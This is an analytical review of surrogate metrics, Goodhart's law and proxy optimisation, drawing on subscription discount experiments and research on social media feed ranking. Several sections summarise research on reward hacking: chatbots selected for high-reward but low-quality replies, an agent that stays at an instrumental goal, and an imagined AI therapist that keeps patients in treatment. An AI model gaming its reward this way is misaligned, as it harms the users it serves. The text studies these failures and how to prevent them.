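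An index can also help decide who should receive a treatment. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used one to choose which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. A discount loses money if the subscriber would have stayed anyway and earns money if it prevents a cancellation, and the net effect may not be clear for years. The paper proves that the index only needs to get the sign of each group's effect right for this choice. If a discount adds $10 per subscriber and the index estimate is $30, the newspaper still makes the right decision. Mistakes are most likely when the true effect is close to zero, which is also where they cost the least.

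In August 2018, the newspaper lowered the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers. It chose them at random, but gave better odds to those who seemed likely to cancel. The index used each subscriber's payments and reading over the following six months to predict later revenue. From these predictions, the researchers learned a rule for who should get the discount, which selected 21% of subscribers.

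Once 18 months had passed, they compared a rule learned from the index, which predicted 18-month revenue, with one learned from actual revenue. The index-based rule earned $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more, so the difference was not statistically significant. Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving nobody a discount. An index that used only the first month's data did no better, probably because the discount was still running and nobody had yet faced the return to full price.

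Yang and colleagues estimate that the method raised revenue by $4–5 million over three years across this experiment and a larger one in 2019. This figure is a projection, because the three-year revenue came from the index. The 18-month comparison is stronger evidence, though its interval includes a meaningful loss. The researchers also warn that other subscription businesses may not do as well, especially with different kinds of offers.

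### Learning surrogates from past experiments

The platform experts in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues were cautious about elaborate indices. They found it hard to improve on an "autosurrogate", which is the early effect on the same metric the company wants to predict, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. Netflix's index was of this kind because it used only early values of the metric it predicted. The experts mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the right decision, which is a less demanding standard than whether they gave an accurate estimate. They also found that managers want to know why an index moved and tend to distrust one that nobody can explain.

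Autosurrogates do worse in some cases. A one-week test has no obvious early version of monthly active users. Travel bookings are so rare that a company needs other signs of interest. Early revenue can mislead when a change earns money at the expense of engagement, and past patterns may not apply to a new product. For a welfare measure, an autosurrogate would be the same survey question asked early. That may work for mood but not for effects that take months to appear, such as losing touch with friends.

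The participants preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from historical records. In historical records, people who use a service heavily this week tend to use it heavily in six months, partly because they have more free time. A change that raises use this week doesn't give anyone more free time. At Pandora, researchers checked estimates from several methods based on historical records against the results of a 21-month advertising experiment. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. An index's confidence intervals don't account for this bias, so they can be narrow even when the estimate is wrong.

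An analyst can instead collect many long experiments and check whether those with larger early effects also had larger late effects. This requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few companies have enough.

Noise creates a less obvious difficulty. Suppose that a company runs tests in which both groups get the same product. By chance, one group will contain slightly more enthusiastic users, who are more active in the first week and also after six months. Across many such tests, the early and late differences will be closely related even though nothing had any effect. In real tests, the slope that an analyst finds is a mixture of the true relationship and this spurious one:

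estimated slope = (b × V + c × N) / (V + N).

Here b is the true slope, V is the variance of the true early effects across experiments, N is the variance of the noise in the early estimates, and c is the slope that noise alone would produce. If early effects have no influence on late ones (b = 0), but c = 0.8 and N is three times V, the estimated slope is 0.6. An analyst would wrongly conclude that raising the early metric by 1 raises the late one by 0.6.

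With ten times as many users per test, the noise variance falls to a tenth and the slope falls to about 0.18. A company that can't run larger tests can randomly split each test's users into two halves and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. Chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so the spurious relationship disappears.

Even a well-estimated surrogate may apply only to the kind of change it was estimated from. Participants generally agreed that a surrogate learned from tests of notifications could badly mislead a team working on ranking. A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once a team tries to raise it. If activity on day 7 predicted activity on day 60 in past tests, a team could send everyone a notification every seven days and raise day-7 activity without raising day-60 activity.

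### Changes that don't end

The discount at *The Boston Globe* ended after eight weeks, well before the six months of measurements were complete, so all of its later effects plausibly worked through what subscribers had done by then. A new ranking algorithm, however, keeps choosing posts after the test is over, and it affects users in month five through what it shows them then. Sigerson and colleagues point out that permanent changes therefore violate surrogacy by definition.

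The resulting error can be large. Suppose that 2% of a service's remaining users leave each week, and that a new ranking raises this to 2.2%. After one week, the difference is 0.2 percentage points. An index fitted to historical data predicts a difference of about 0.1 points after 26 weeks, because it applies the old rate to everyone who remains after the first week. If the ranking stays in place and the weekly rates don't change, 56.1% of users will remain after 26 weeks instead of 59.1%, a difference of 3 points. The predicted effect has the right sign but is only about a twenty-fifth of the actual one.

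An analyst who knows that a change is permanent can instead project the new weekly rate forward. This assumes that what happens next depends only on a user's present state, which statisticians call a Markov structure. The assumption fails if users get used to the ranking or tire of it. The ranking may also change, because engineers keep revising it and the algorithm learns from new data. A six-month experiment may then measure several rankings rather than the one the company first tested.

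Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate. Netflix and *The Boston Globe* could make such checks with records they already kept. A company that wants an index for welfare must also survey people at the end of its long experiments, including those who stopped using the product.

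## What happens when a proxy is optimised

A surrogate index can match the results of past experiments and still fail once a company adopts it as an objective. This is because teams will then favour any change that raises the index, including changes that do not improve the outcome it predicts.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant: random error in the measure, selection of extreme cases, broken causal links, and gaming by people who know the measure, such as the publishers who kept writing clickbait after Facebook began to penalise it.

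### Selecting extreme cases

Suppose a measure equals the goal plus a random error. The highest-scoring option will tend to have an error that raises its score, so the result will be worse than the score suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the damage depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect is weak, and a higher score still means a better result on average. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from error, and among those options a higher score goes with a worse result.

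Selection does more harm when the highest-scoring options are unusual ones on which nobody has tested the measure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a chatbot can write three replies to a question. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

| Reply | How often the chatbot writes it | Quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
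|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Reward and quality correlate at about 0.88 across the chatbot's usual replies, so a developer who checked the reward on a sample of them would probably be satisfied. But reply C has the highest reward and the lowest quality. Suppose the developer has the chatbot write several drafts and sends the user the one with the highest reward.

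| Number of drafts | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four drafts, the chatbot usually avoids reply B and rarely produces reply C, so quality improves. With a hundred drafts, at least one is reply C 87% of the time, and the developer's rule then selects it. The reward rises as the number of drafts grows. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in training, where a high reward goes with real quality early on but later depends on superficial features.

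### Broken causal links

A proxy can also fail on ordinary cases. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes a causal form of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy doesn't cause the goal, so changing the proxy may not change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers take more words. A reward model that learns from such answers may treat length as a sign of quality, and training on that reward will then produce longer answers that are no more informative.

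If informative answers tend to be longer, length could still help in choosing an informative one from answers that people have already written. It stops being useful when the system can add words without adding information. The tutoring tool that raised completion of practice questions by supplying the answers failed for much the same reason.

The two kinds of failure call for different checks. To check for failures in extreme cases, developers can have people judge the highest-scoring outputs instead of a typical sample. To test whether the proxy affects the outcome, they have to change the proxy deliberately and measure the effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that designers need to validate a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. It adds that these mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always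 reduce performance.

### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that omits some of what people value. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them. The attributes share limited resources, such as money or attention, so only states s that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designers give the system a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the system keeps changing the state to push the proxy towards its maximum.

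Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on a screen. Diversity and well-being are harder to measure than revenue, so suppose the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality. Suppose also that the feed starts out diverse and good for the community but earns little, and that no attribute can fall below 0. The system might then move through these states:

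| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Raising the proxy increases utility until all four attributes are equal. After that, further increases reduce utility, and the last 0.14-point increase reduces it by 1.86 points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could get a higher score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a finite set of evaluation criteria must underinvest in the kinds of quality those criteria leave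 out.

Low values for the omitted attributes aren't always bad overall, and the main theorem specifies when they are. It assumes that U and C are continuous and increase with every attribute. It covers every continuous proxy that omits at least one attribute and increases with each attribute it includes. The theorem's condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. This condition holds if and only if, for every such proxy, every attribute it omits and every u, however low, there is some threshold such that optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or less if the omitted attribute's lowest possible value is below that threshold.

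Compactness roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse than u. This is likely if attributes have diminishing returns, so that each further unit of revenue, for example, adds less utility for the resources it uses. The result doesn't depend on which optimisation algorithm the system uses. The recommender example meets the theorem's assumptions only for values of 0 and above, because squaring makes negative values use up resources too. The system therefore gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below 0, and the loss stays small.

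Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. One is to prevent the system from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. This is safe but may achieve little. In the example, the feed already uses all its resources, so holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no room for improvement. The system would also have to protect attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult.

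The other remedy is to let people change the proxy as the state changes. They should include the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", meaning how much utility an attribute adds relative to the resources it uses:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

In the example, the sensitivity to attribute i is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality but only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is initially the right one. Once every attribute reaches 5, all the sensitivities are 0.1, and people should stop the system.

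This method guarantees improvement only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often people check it, and never lowers an attribute the proxy omits unless doing so raises the proxy's value. If the system might waste resources, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately.

Combining the remedies works better in theory. At each stage, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the rest fixed. The feed could trade diversity for revenue until both reach 5, then do the same with well-being and engagement quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process leads to the best possible state if the compactness condition holds, U is concave and C is convex. The last two conditions rule out increasing returns.

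### When the model predicts harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts that optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for predicting harm. In his example, utility is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can fall below 0, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. The resulting utility of 4.25 is a loss if both started at 3 (utility 6) but a gain if both started at 2 (utility 4). The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether people end up worse off than they started. It implies only that they would if beauty could fall low enough.

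Neth also considers the condition too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. There may be a limit to how bad things can get, but optimising a proxy could still do harm. He shows this by rescaling utility in the same example so that it always lies between 0 and 1. Every state keeps its rank and the system does the same damage, but compactness no longer holds.

He proposes two replacements. Under "Minimal Balance", every state with the highest possible utility has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to the best state, although it may still improve on the present. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted attribute is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Optimising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing.

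Actual Balance is a better guide for a designer because it compares the outcome with the present, but it is stronger than necessary. In the recommender example, a feed with no diversity could have a utility of 17.3 if the other three attributes were equal, and so could one with no well-being. Both utilities are above the starting value of 16, so Actual Balance does not hold. Yet optimising the proxy lowers utility to 14.1, because it removes both diversity and well-being. It would be enough for the present to be better than every state in which all the omitted attributes are at their minimum.

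That weaker condition is very close to the conclusion it supports, since we already know that optimisation ends in such a state. Neth's argument therefore doesn't establish that optimising proxies is generally harmful. Its main use is to show that designers need to ask whether people would be worse off than they are now if everything the proxy omits were as low as possible. For a feed whose proxy omits users' well-being, the answer is probably yes.

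A real system may not get that far. Neth acknowledges that his results concern the long run and don't show how quickly harm appears. The proof also assumes that lowering an omitted attribute frees resources for the proxy, which isn't always true. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos eventually raised watch time, so quality and watch time weren't competing over a few months. A platform also has some reason to protect attributes its revenue depends on. The people most exposed are those whose welfare doesn't affect the proxy, such as the residents of a street that a navigation app fills with traffic.

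Neth doubts that designers could change proxies according to sensitivity, because they would need to measure every attribute and its effect on utility. If they could do that, they wouldn't need a proxy. His more modest suggestion is to optimise the best available proxy and stop if things are getting worse overall. This requires knowing only the direction of change, but something else may have caused a decline, and harm may appear late. A company can account for other causes by running an A/B test, but it would still have to wait for any delayed harm to appear.

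He also suggests a way to work out what better measurement is worth. In the recommender example, the best state has a utility of 20, and optimising the proxy ends at 14.1. Measuring and maximising true utility would therefore be worth up to 5.9 points, even though optimising the proxy lowers utility by only 1.9 from the start.

### Treating means as ends

A proxy can also fail because it includes an instrumental goal, which people want only because it helps them reach a terminal goal. A terminal goal is one they want for its own sake. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of chess, where winning is the only terminal goal and players protect their queen because it helps them win.

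People's choices don't show whether they value something for itself or as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she chose them for her health.

The paper shows how much this confusion can matter with an agent, a system that chooses and carries out sequences of actions itself. The agent can be in one of three states, and at each step it chooses to move or stay:

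- In the common state, it earns 0. If it tries to move, it has a small chance ε of reaching the instrumental goal and otherwise remains where it is.
- At the instrumental goal, it earns −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the terminal goal, it earns a large reward M and then returns to the common state, whatever it chooses.

Suppose M = 20 and ε = 0.01. On average, an agent that always moves spends 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, so it earns 19 every 102 steps. Now suppose the designer's proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of 1 for the instrumental goal instead of −1.

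| What the agent does | Average proxy reward per step | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves | (1 + 20)/102 ≈ 0.21 | (−1 + 20)/102 ≈ 0.19 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | 1 | −1 |

Staying has almost five times the proxy reward and the worst possible true reward. The agent can collect the instrumental goal's reward of 1 at every step, but it can reach the terminal goal, which has a reward of 20, only about once every hundred steps. Staying is the best policy under the proxy whenever the reward for the instrumental goal is more than 0.198, or about 1% of the reward for the terminal goal.

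To say how far a proxy confuses means with ends, Marklund and colleagues use the value of a state, V*. This is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible, counted relative to its long-run average. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 18.6 and the terminal goal about 19.8. The instrumental goal's value is high despite its negative reward because the terminal goal is one step away. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if

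c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

for some c > 0, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k only change the scale, and β is the degree of conflation. For the proxy in the example, β is about 0.10. With these values of M and ε, anything above about 0.06 is enough to make the agent stay at the instrumental goal.

Theorem 1 generalises this to any minimum degree of conflation, β, above zero. If M is large enough and ε small enough, any policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1. The proof in the extended version of the paper uses M > 9/β² and ε < β/3. These bounds are sufficient but not necessary, since a β of 0.10 would require M above 900 and the example already fails at M = 20.

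The theorem covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of conflation is probably too restrictive to hold exactly in practice. They expect similar problems when a system can only rarely reach its real goal but can easily remain in a promising state that itself gives little reward.

They also explain why rewards learned from people's choices may have this fault. People often judge a sequence of actions by where it seems to be heading, while the standard method assumes that they judge only what has happened so far. The paper proves that if people compare single steps in this way, and enough comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals V* apart from a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). With longer sequences, the result is a mixture of reward and value. Van Roy describes an alternative that models each choice as depending on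 both the reward so far and the value of the final state, then learns the two separately.

Researchers have seen this failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where players have to cross a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands repeatedly. Treatment asks patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system rewarded for each short success might keep arranging them, since a patient who recovers stops coming and brings no further reward. The developer could fix this when it became apparent, but the next version might get stuck at a different intermediate step.

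If developers replace clicks with targets that experts consider good for people, such as completed practice questions, daily steps or short periods without hand-washing, the new targets are still means to an end. Experts choose them because they usually lead to something worthwhile, which also makes them easy to mistake for ends.

A surrogate index has the same problem if a designer uses it as a reward, because it estimates a later outcome and is therefore closer to a value than to a reward. If the designer gives the index as a reward at every step, the system gets credit repeatedly for keeping someone in a state that predicts a good outcome. In the three-state example, an agent rewarded with V* would receive 18.6 per step by staying at the instrumental goal and only about 0.38 by continuing to move. Using the index once to compare two versions of a product does not cause this problem.

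Rewarding changes in the index avoids this repeated payment. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell on how to reward progress without altering which policies are best. In its simplest form, without discounting, the designer keeps the true reward and adds the change in some estimate Φ from one state to the next:

r(s) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

If Φ is V*, reaching the instrumental goal adds 18.6 to the reward, reaching the terminal goal adds another 1.2, and returning to the common state subtracts 19.8. These changes sum to zero over each cycle, and staying in one place adds nothing. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal therefore earns −1 and one that keeps moving earns 0.19, the same as under the true reward.

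The formula must still include the true reward, which is a problem when the outcome is someone's welfare next year. A designer could instead give the index as a reward only once, at the end of a fixed period. This removes the incentive to collect it repeatedly, but any error in the index remains.

### When optimising a proxy still helps

Choosing among four drafts improved the chatbot's replies even though the reward was flawed. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains when a designer can rely on such an improvement. The base policy is how the system behaves before anyone optimises the proxy. A proxy is acceptable if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy.

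Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when humans are driving normally, because faster traffic usually gets people home sooner. The definition allows the proxy to be badly wrong in situations that rarely or never arise under the base policy. This is more realistic than an earlier standard by Skalse and colleagues. Under that standard, as Laidlaw and colleagues describe it, a proxy is "unhackable" only if it is equivalent to the true reward apart from its scale.

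Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a designer can guarantee an improvement by limiting how far the system departs from the base policy. The guarantee has this form, with each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

The quantity χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures the departure. It is 0 if behaviour doesn't change, and it grows quickly when the system often does things that the base policy rarely did. The formula subtracts the largest part of the proxy gain that could be due to whatever the proxy measures besides the true reward. In the chatbot example, where ρ is about 0.88, it gives these results:

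| Number of drafts | Departure (χ²) | Guaranteed change in quality | Actual change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | at least +0.08 | +0.10 |
| 20 | 5.4 | at least −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 36.7 | at least −0.30 | −0.28 |

A developer who knew the correlation could therefore have stopped at a small number of drafts without seeing reply C. A weaker proxy allows much less optimisation. With a correlation of 0.3, the improvement guaranteed by the same proxy gain and departure as with four drafts would be almost zero.

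Chatbot developers already use a limit of this kind in RLHF, which usually includes a penalty for departing from the original model's choice of words. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising changes in the situations the system reaches as well as in individual actions, and measuring those changes with χ² divergence instead of the usual KL divergence. For a feed, this would mean monitoring how users' weeks change as well as how each ranking differs from the old one, since small daily differences can add up.

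The researchers tested the idea on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. In all four, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a limit gave worse results than the base policy. Optimising it with their penalty gave better results than the base policy. They could check this because they had defined a true reward for each test. A company has no such benchmark for welfare, so it would have to estimate the correlation from surveys or other long-term outcomes under its present system.

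Limiting the system's capabilities can serve a similar purpose. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based only on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, while limiting its capabilities by the right amount yields valuable results. In the paper's model, random behaviour is safe because causing great harm takes competence. The argument is about agents far more capable than a ranking algorithm, but the hundred-draft chatbot also does worse than the four-draft one because it searches harder.

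A limit on optimisation can be temporary. After each restricted change, a company can survey people again, estimate the correlation under the new behaviour, and treat that behaviour as the next base policy. Each round takes as long as the outcome takes to appear, so a company that wants to optimise faster must assume a correlation it measured under an older system still holds.

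## What happened when social media feeds were given other objectives

Social media feeds provide the largest real-world trials of objectives other than plain engagement. In 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its feed, citing users' well-being. Researchers have since altered volunteers' feeds from outside the platforms and measured the effects on political hostility, well-being and time spent.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

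In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He justified the change by claiming that using social media to connect with people we care about can be good for our well-being and make us feel less lonely (GBH, 2018). He contrasted this with watching videos or reading news, which he said was too often "just a passive experience" (Nieman Lab, 2018).

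*Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) describes the update's aim as more connection with people and less consumption of media in isolation. Facebook already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. In his January announcement, Mosseri, the head of the feed, said that Facebook would also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. Facebook therefore pursued a goal about loneliness by predicting interactions.

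That prediction could be a poor proxy. A post can attract many comments because it starts an argument, and on X, replies seem to reflect what people value less accurately than likes do. Interaction may also be linked to well-being without causing it, so a feed that prompts more comments won't necessarily make anyone happier.

Facebook accepted some loss of engagement. Axios' *Facebook chooses friends over publishers* (2018) describes its new feed ranking as a shift away from "time spent" as a measure of success. On 31 January, Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had reduced the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 5%. The company had announced the new ranking less than three weeks earlier and planned to introduce it over several months, so earlier changes probably caused much of the fall. Zuckerberg expected people to interact more over time and the company to do better in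 the long run.

Neither a fall in time spent nor a rise in comments shows whether people are better off. To find out whether the change did what Zuckerberg hoped, someone would have to compare the well-being of people with the new feed to that of similar people with the old one.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, made a comparison of this kind without the platforms' cooperation by building a browser extension that altered feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. When a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. The server waited half a second before responding for all participants, including the control group, so that a slower feed couldn't explain any difference between groups.

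The researchers tested five ranking algorithms. Three came from a competition that academics judged on scientific interest and feasibility. The researchers chose the other two, which used text classifiers from Jigsaw, a part of Google that helped fund the study. Most of the algorithms promoted "bridging" content, which is meant to improve understanding between opposing groups.

- Uprank Bridging (chosen by the researchers) moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
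- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (chosen by the researchers) did the same and also moved insults, threats and moral outrage down.
- Challenging Stereotypes (from the competition) replaced the most political fifth of the posts with ones that defied expectations about a party, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- Diverse Approval (from the competition) replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
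- Add News (from the competition) inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied political leanings, up to 15% of what a person saw.

These classifiers are proxies too. The team dropped one meant to detect nuance because it mostly responded to comment length. They didn't systematically validate the language model's scores in Diverse Approval.

The study ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election, from September to February. About 17,000 people installed the extension, and the researchers analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. The extension randomly assigned each person to a ranker or to a control group that saw the platforms' normal ranking. The researchers surveyed participants again in the week before the election, when 5,700 responded, and in the week before the January inauguration, when 3,739 responded. They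 compared the change in each ranker group's answers with the change in the control group's. Many people dropped out, but at similar rates in every group.

### Slightly less hostility and a slightly worse experience

The main result concerns affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. The researchers measured it by combining a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) with how comfortable people were with having friends from each party. They measured experience with four questions about each platform, which asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world.

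The table gives the changes in standard deviations. The 95% intervals follow from the standard errors that Stray and colleagues report.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Quality of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 (−0.062 to 0.012) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 (−0.053 to 0.021) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 (−0.097 to −0.031) |
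| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 (−0.045 to 0.025) |
| Add News | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 (−0.103 to −0.033) |
| All five together | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) | −0.038 (−0.062 to −0.014) |

All five estimates for polarisation are negative, but only two are statistically significant, and the study is too small to show which ranker works best. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40. Stray and colleagues compare this to reversing two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. But the interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1, so the thermometer result alone is compatible with no change.

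The researchers had registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If none of the rankers had an effect, ten independent tests would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual threshold of 0.05. A strict correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold to 0.005. The result for experience (p-value about 0.002) meets that threshold, but the result for polarisation (about 0.02) doesn't. Polarisation does have the best claim to be the main test, because the researchers designed four of the five rankers to reduce it. Even so, the evidence that the rankers made people's experience worse is stronger than the evidence that they reduced hostility.

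The study's abstract describes the worse experience as an increase in negative experiences, but the index combines good and bad experiences, so people may instead have had fewer good ones. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the plan for the study, listed connections and experiences as separate outcomes, which the researchers later merged. Most of the decline came from Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that people may have missed posts from accounts they follow. But Diverse Approval also replaced posts with ones from unfamiliar accounts, without causing a detectable decline.

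Add News had the largest estimated effects on both hostility, which it reduced, and users' experience, which it made worse. It was meant to improve people's knowledge of the news but didn't, so it's unclear how it reduced polarisation. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on whose welfare counts, because users have the worse experience while much of the benefit of a less hostile electorate goes to other people.

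The researchers measured well-being with five questions from the World Health Organization, such as how often people had felt cheerful or had woken up feeling rested. Well-being changed by −0.003 standard deviations (interval −0.040 to 0.034). They also found no significant effect on empathy for the other party or support for political violence, though people's general trust in others rose slightly.

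### What happened to time spent

According to Stray and colleagues, participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (about 7% of average use), 0.20 fewer on Reddit (about 11%) and 0.32 more on X (about 11%). Total time across the three platforms fell by about 2%, which was not statistically significant.

These figures probably describe only the two bridging rankers that the researchers chose themselves, for which the paper reports almost identical numbers. The statistical model compares people who share a start date. Most of the control group started at the same time as users of those two rankers, about a month before users of the other three, so the model had few people to compare with the later users. The separate results for each ranker don't have this problem. In those results, time on X fell by half a minute a day under Diverse Approval, and a simple average of all five rankers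 gives an increase on X of about 0.13 minutes instead of 0.32.

Every ranker had a small effect on total use, with estimates ranging from a loss of 0.3 minutes a day to a gain of 0.06. This supports the claim that reducing hostility doesn't require a large loss of engagement. But each company cares about use of its own platform, and four of the five rankers reduced time on Facebook by 5% to 8%. Facebook's managers accepted a loss of about that size in 2018, but they might not accept one again.

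### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

An earlier experiment changed feeds for a shorter time but targeted hostile posts more directly. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day study of 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

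For the first three days, everyone had a normal feed. For the next seven, the researchers ran two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, they moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced the number people saw by 91%. In the other, they inserted extra hostile posts, which increased the number by 23%.

People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Opposite changes to the feed produced opposite results, which is good evidence of a causal effect. Most participants reported no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, gives similar figures for the version published in 2025. It quotes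 her explaining that concerns about censorship led the team not to remove any posts.

Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar to this result, but the two studies measured different things. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues measured the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other, which also narrows if people come to like their own party less. Their estimates suggest that people warmed to the other party and cooled towards their own, but neither change was statistically significant on its own. The two studies therefore support each other less than their similar results suggest.

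The X experiment found no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts, but it was too small to settle the question. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they viewed, compared with 0.74% in the control group. A repost rate more than a third lower would matter to a company if the difference were real, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger study might detect differences.

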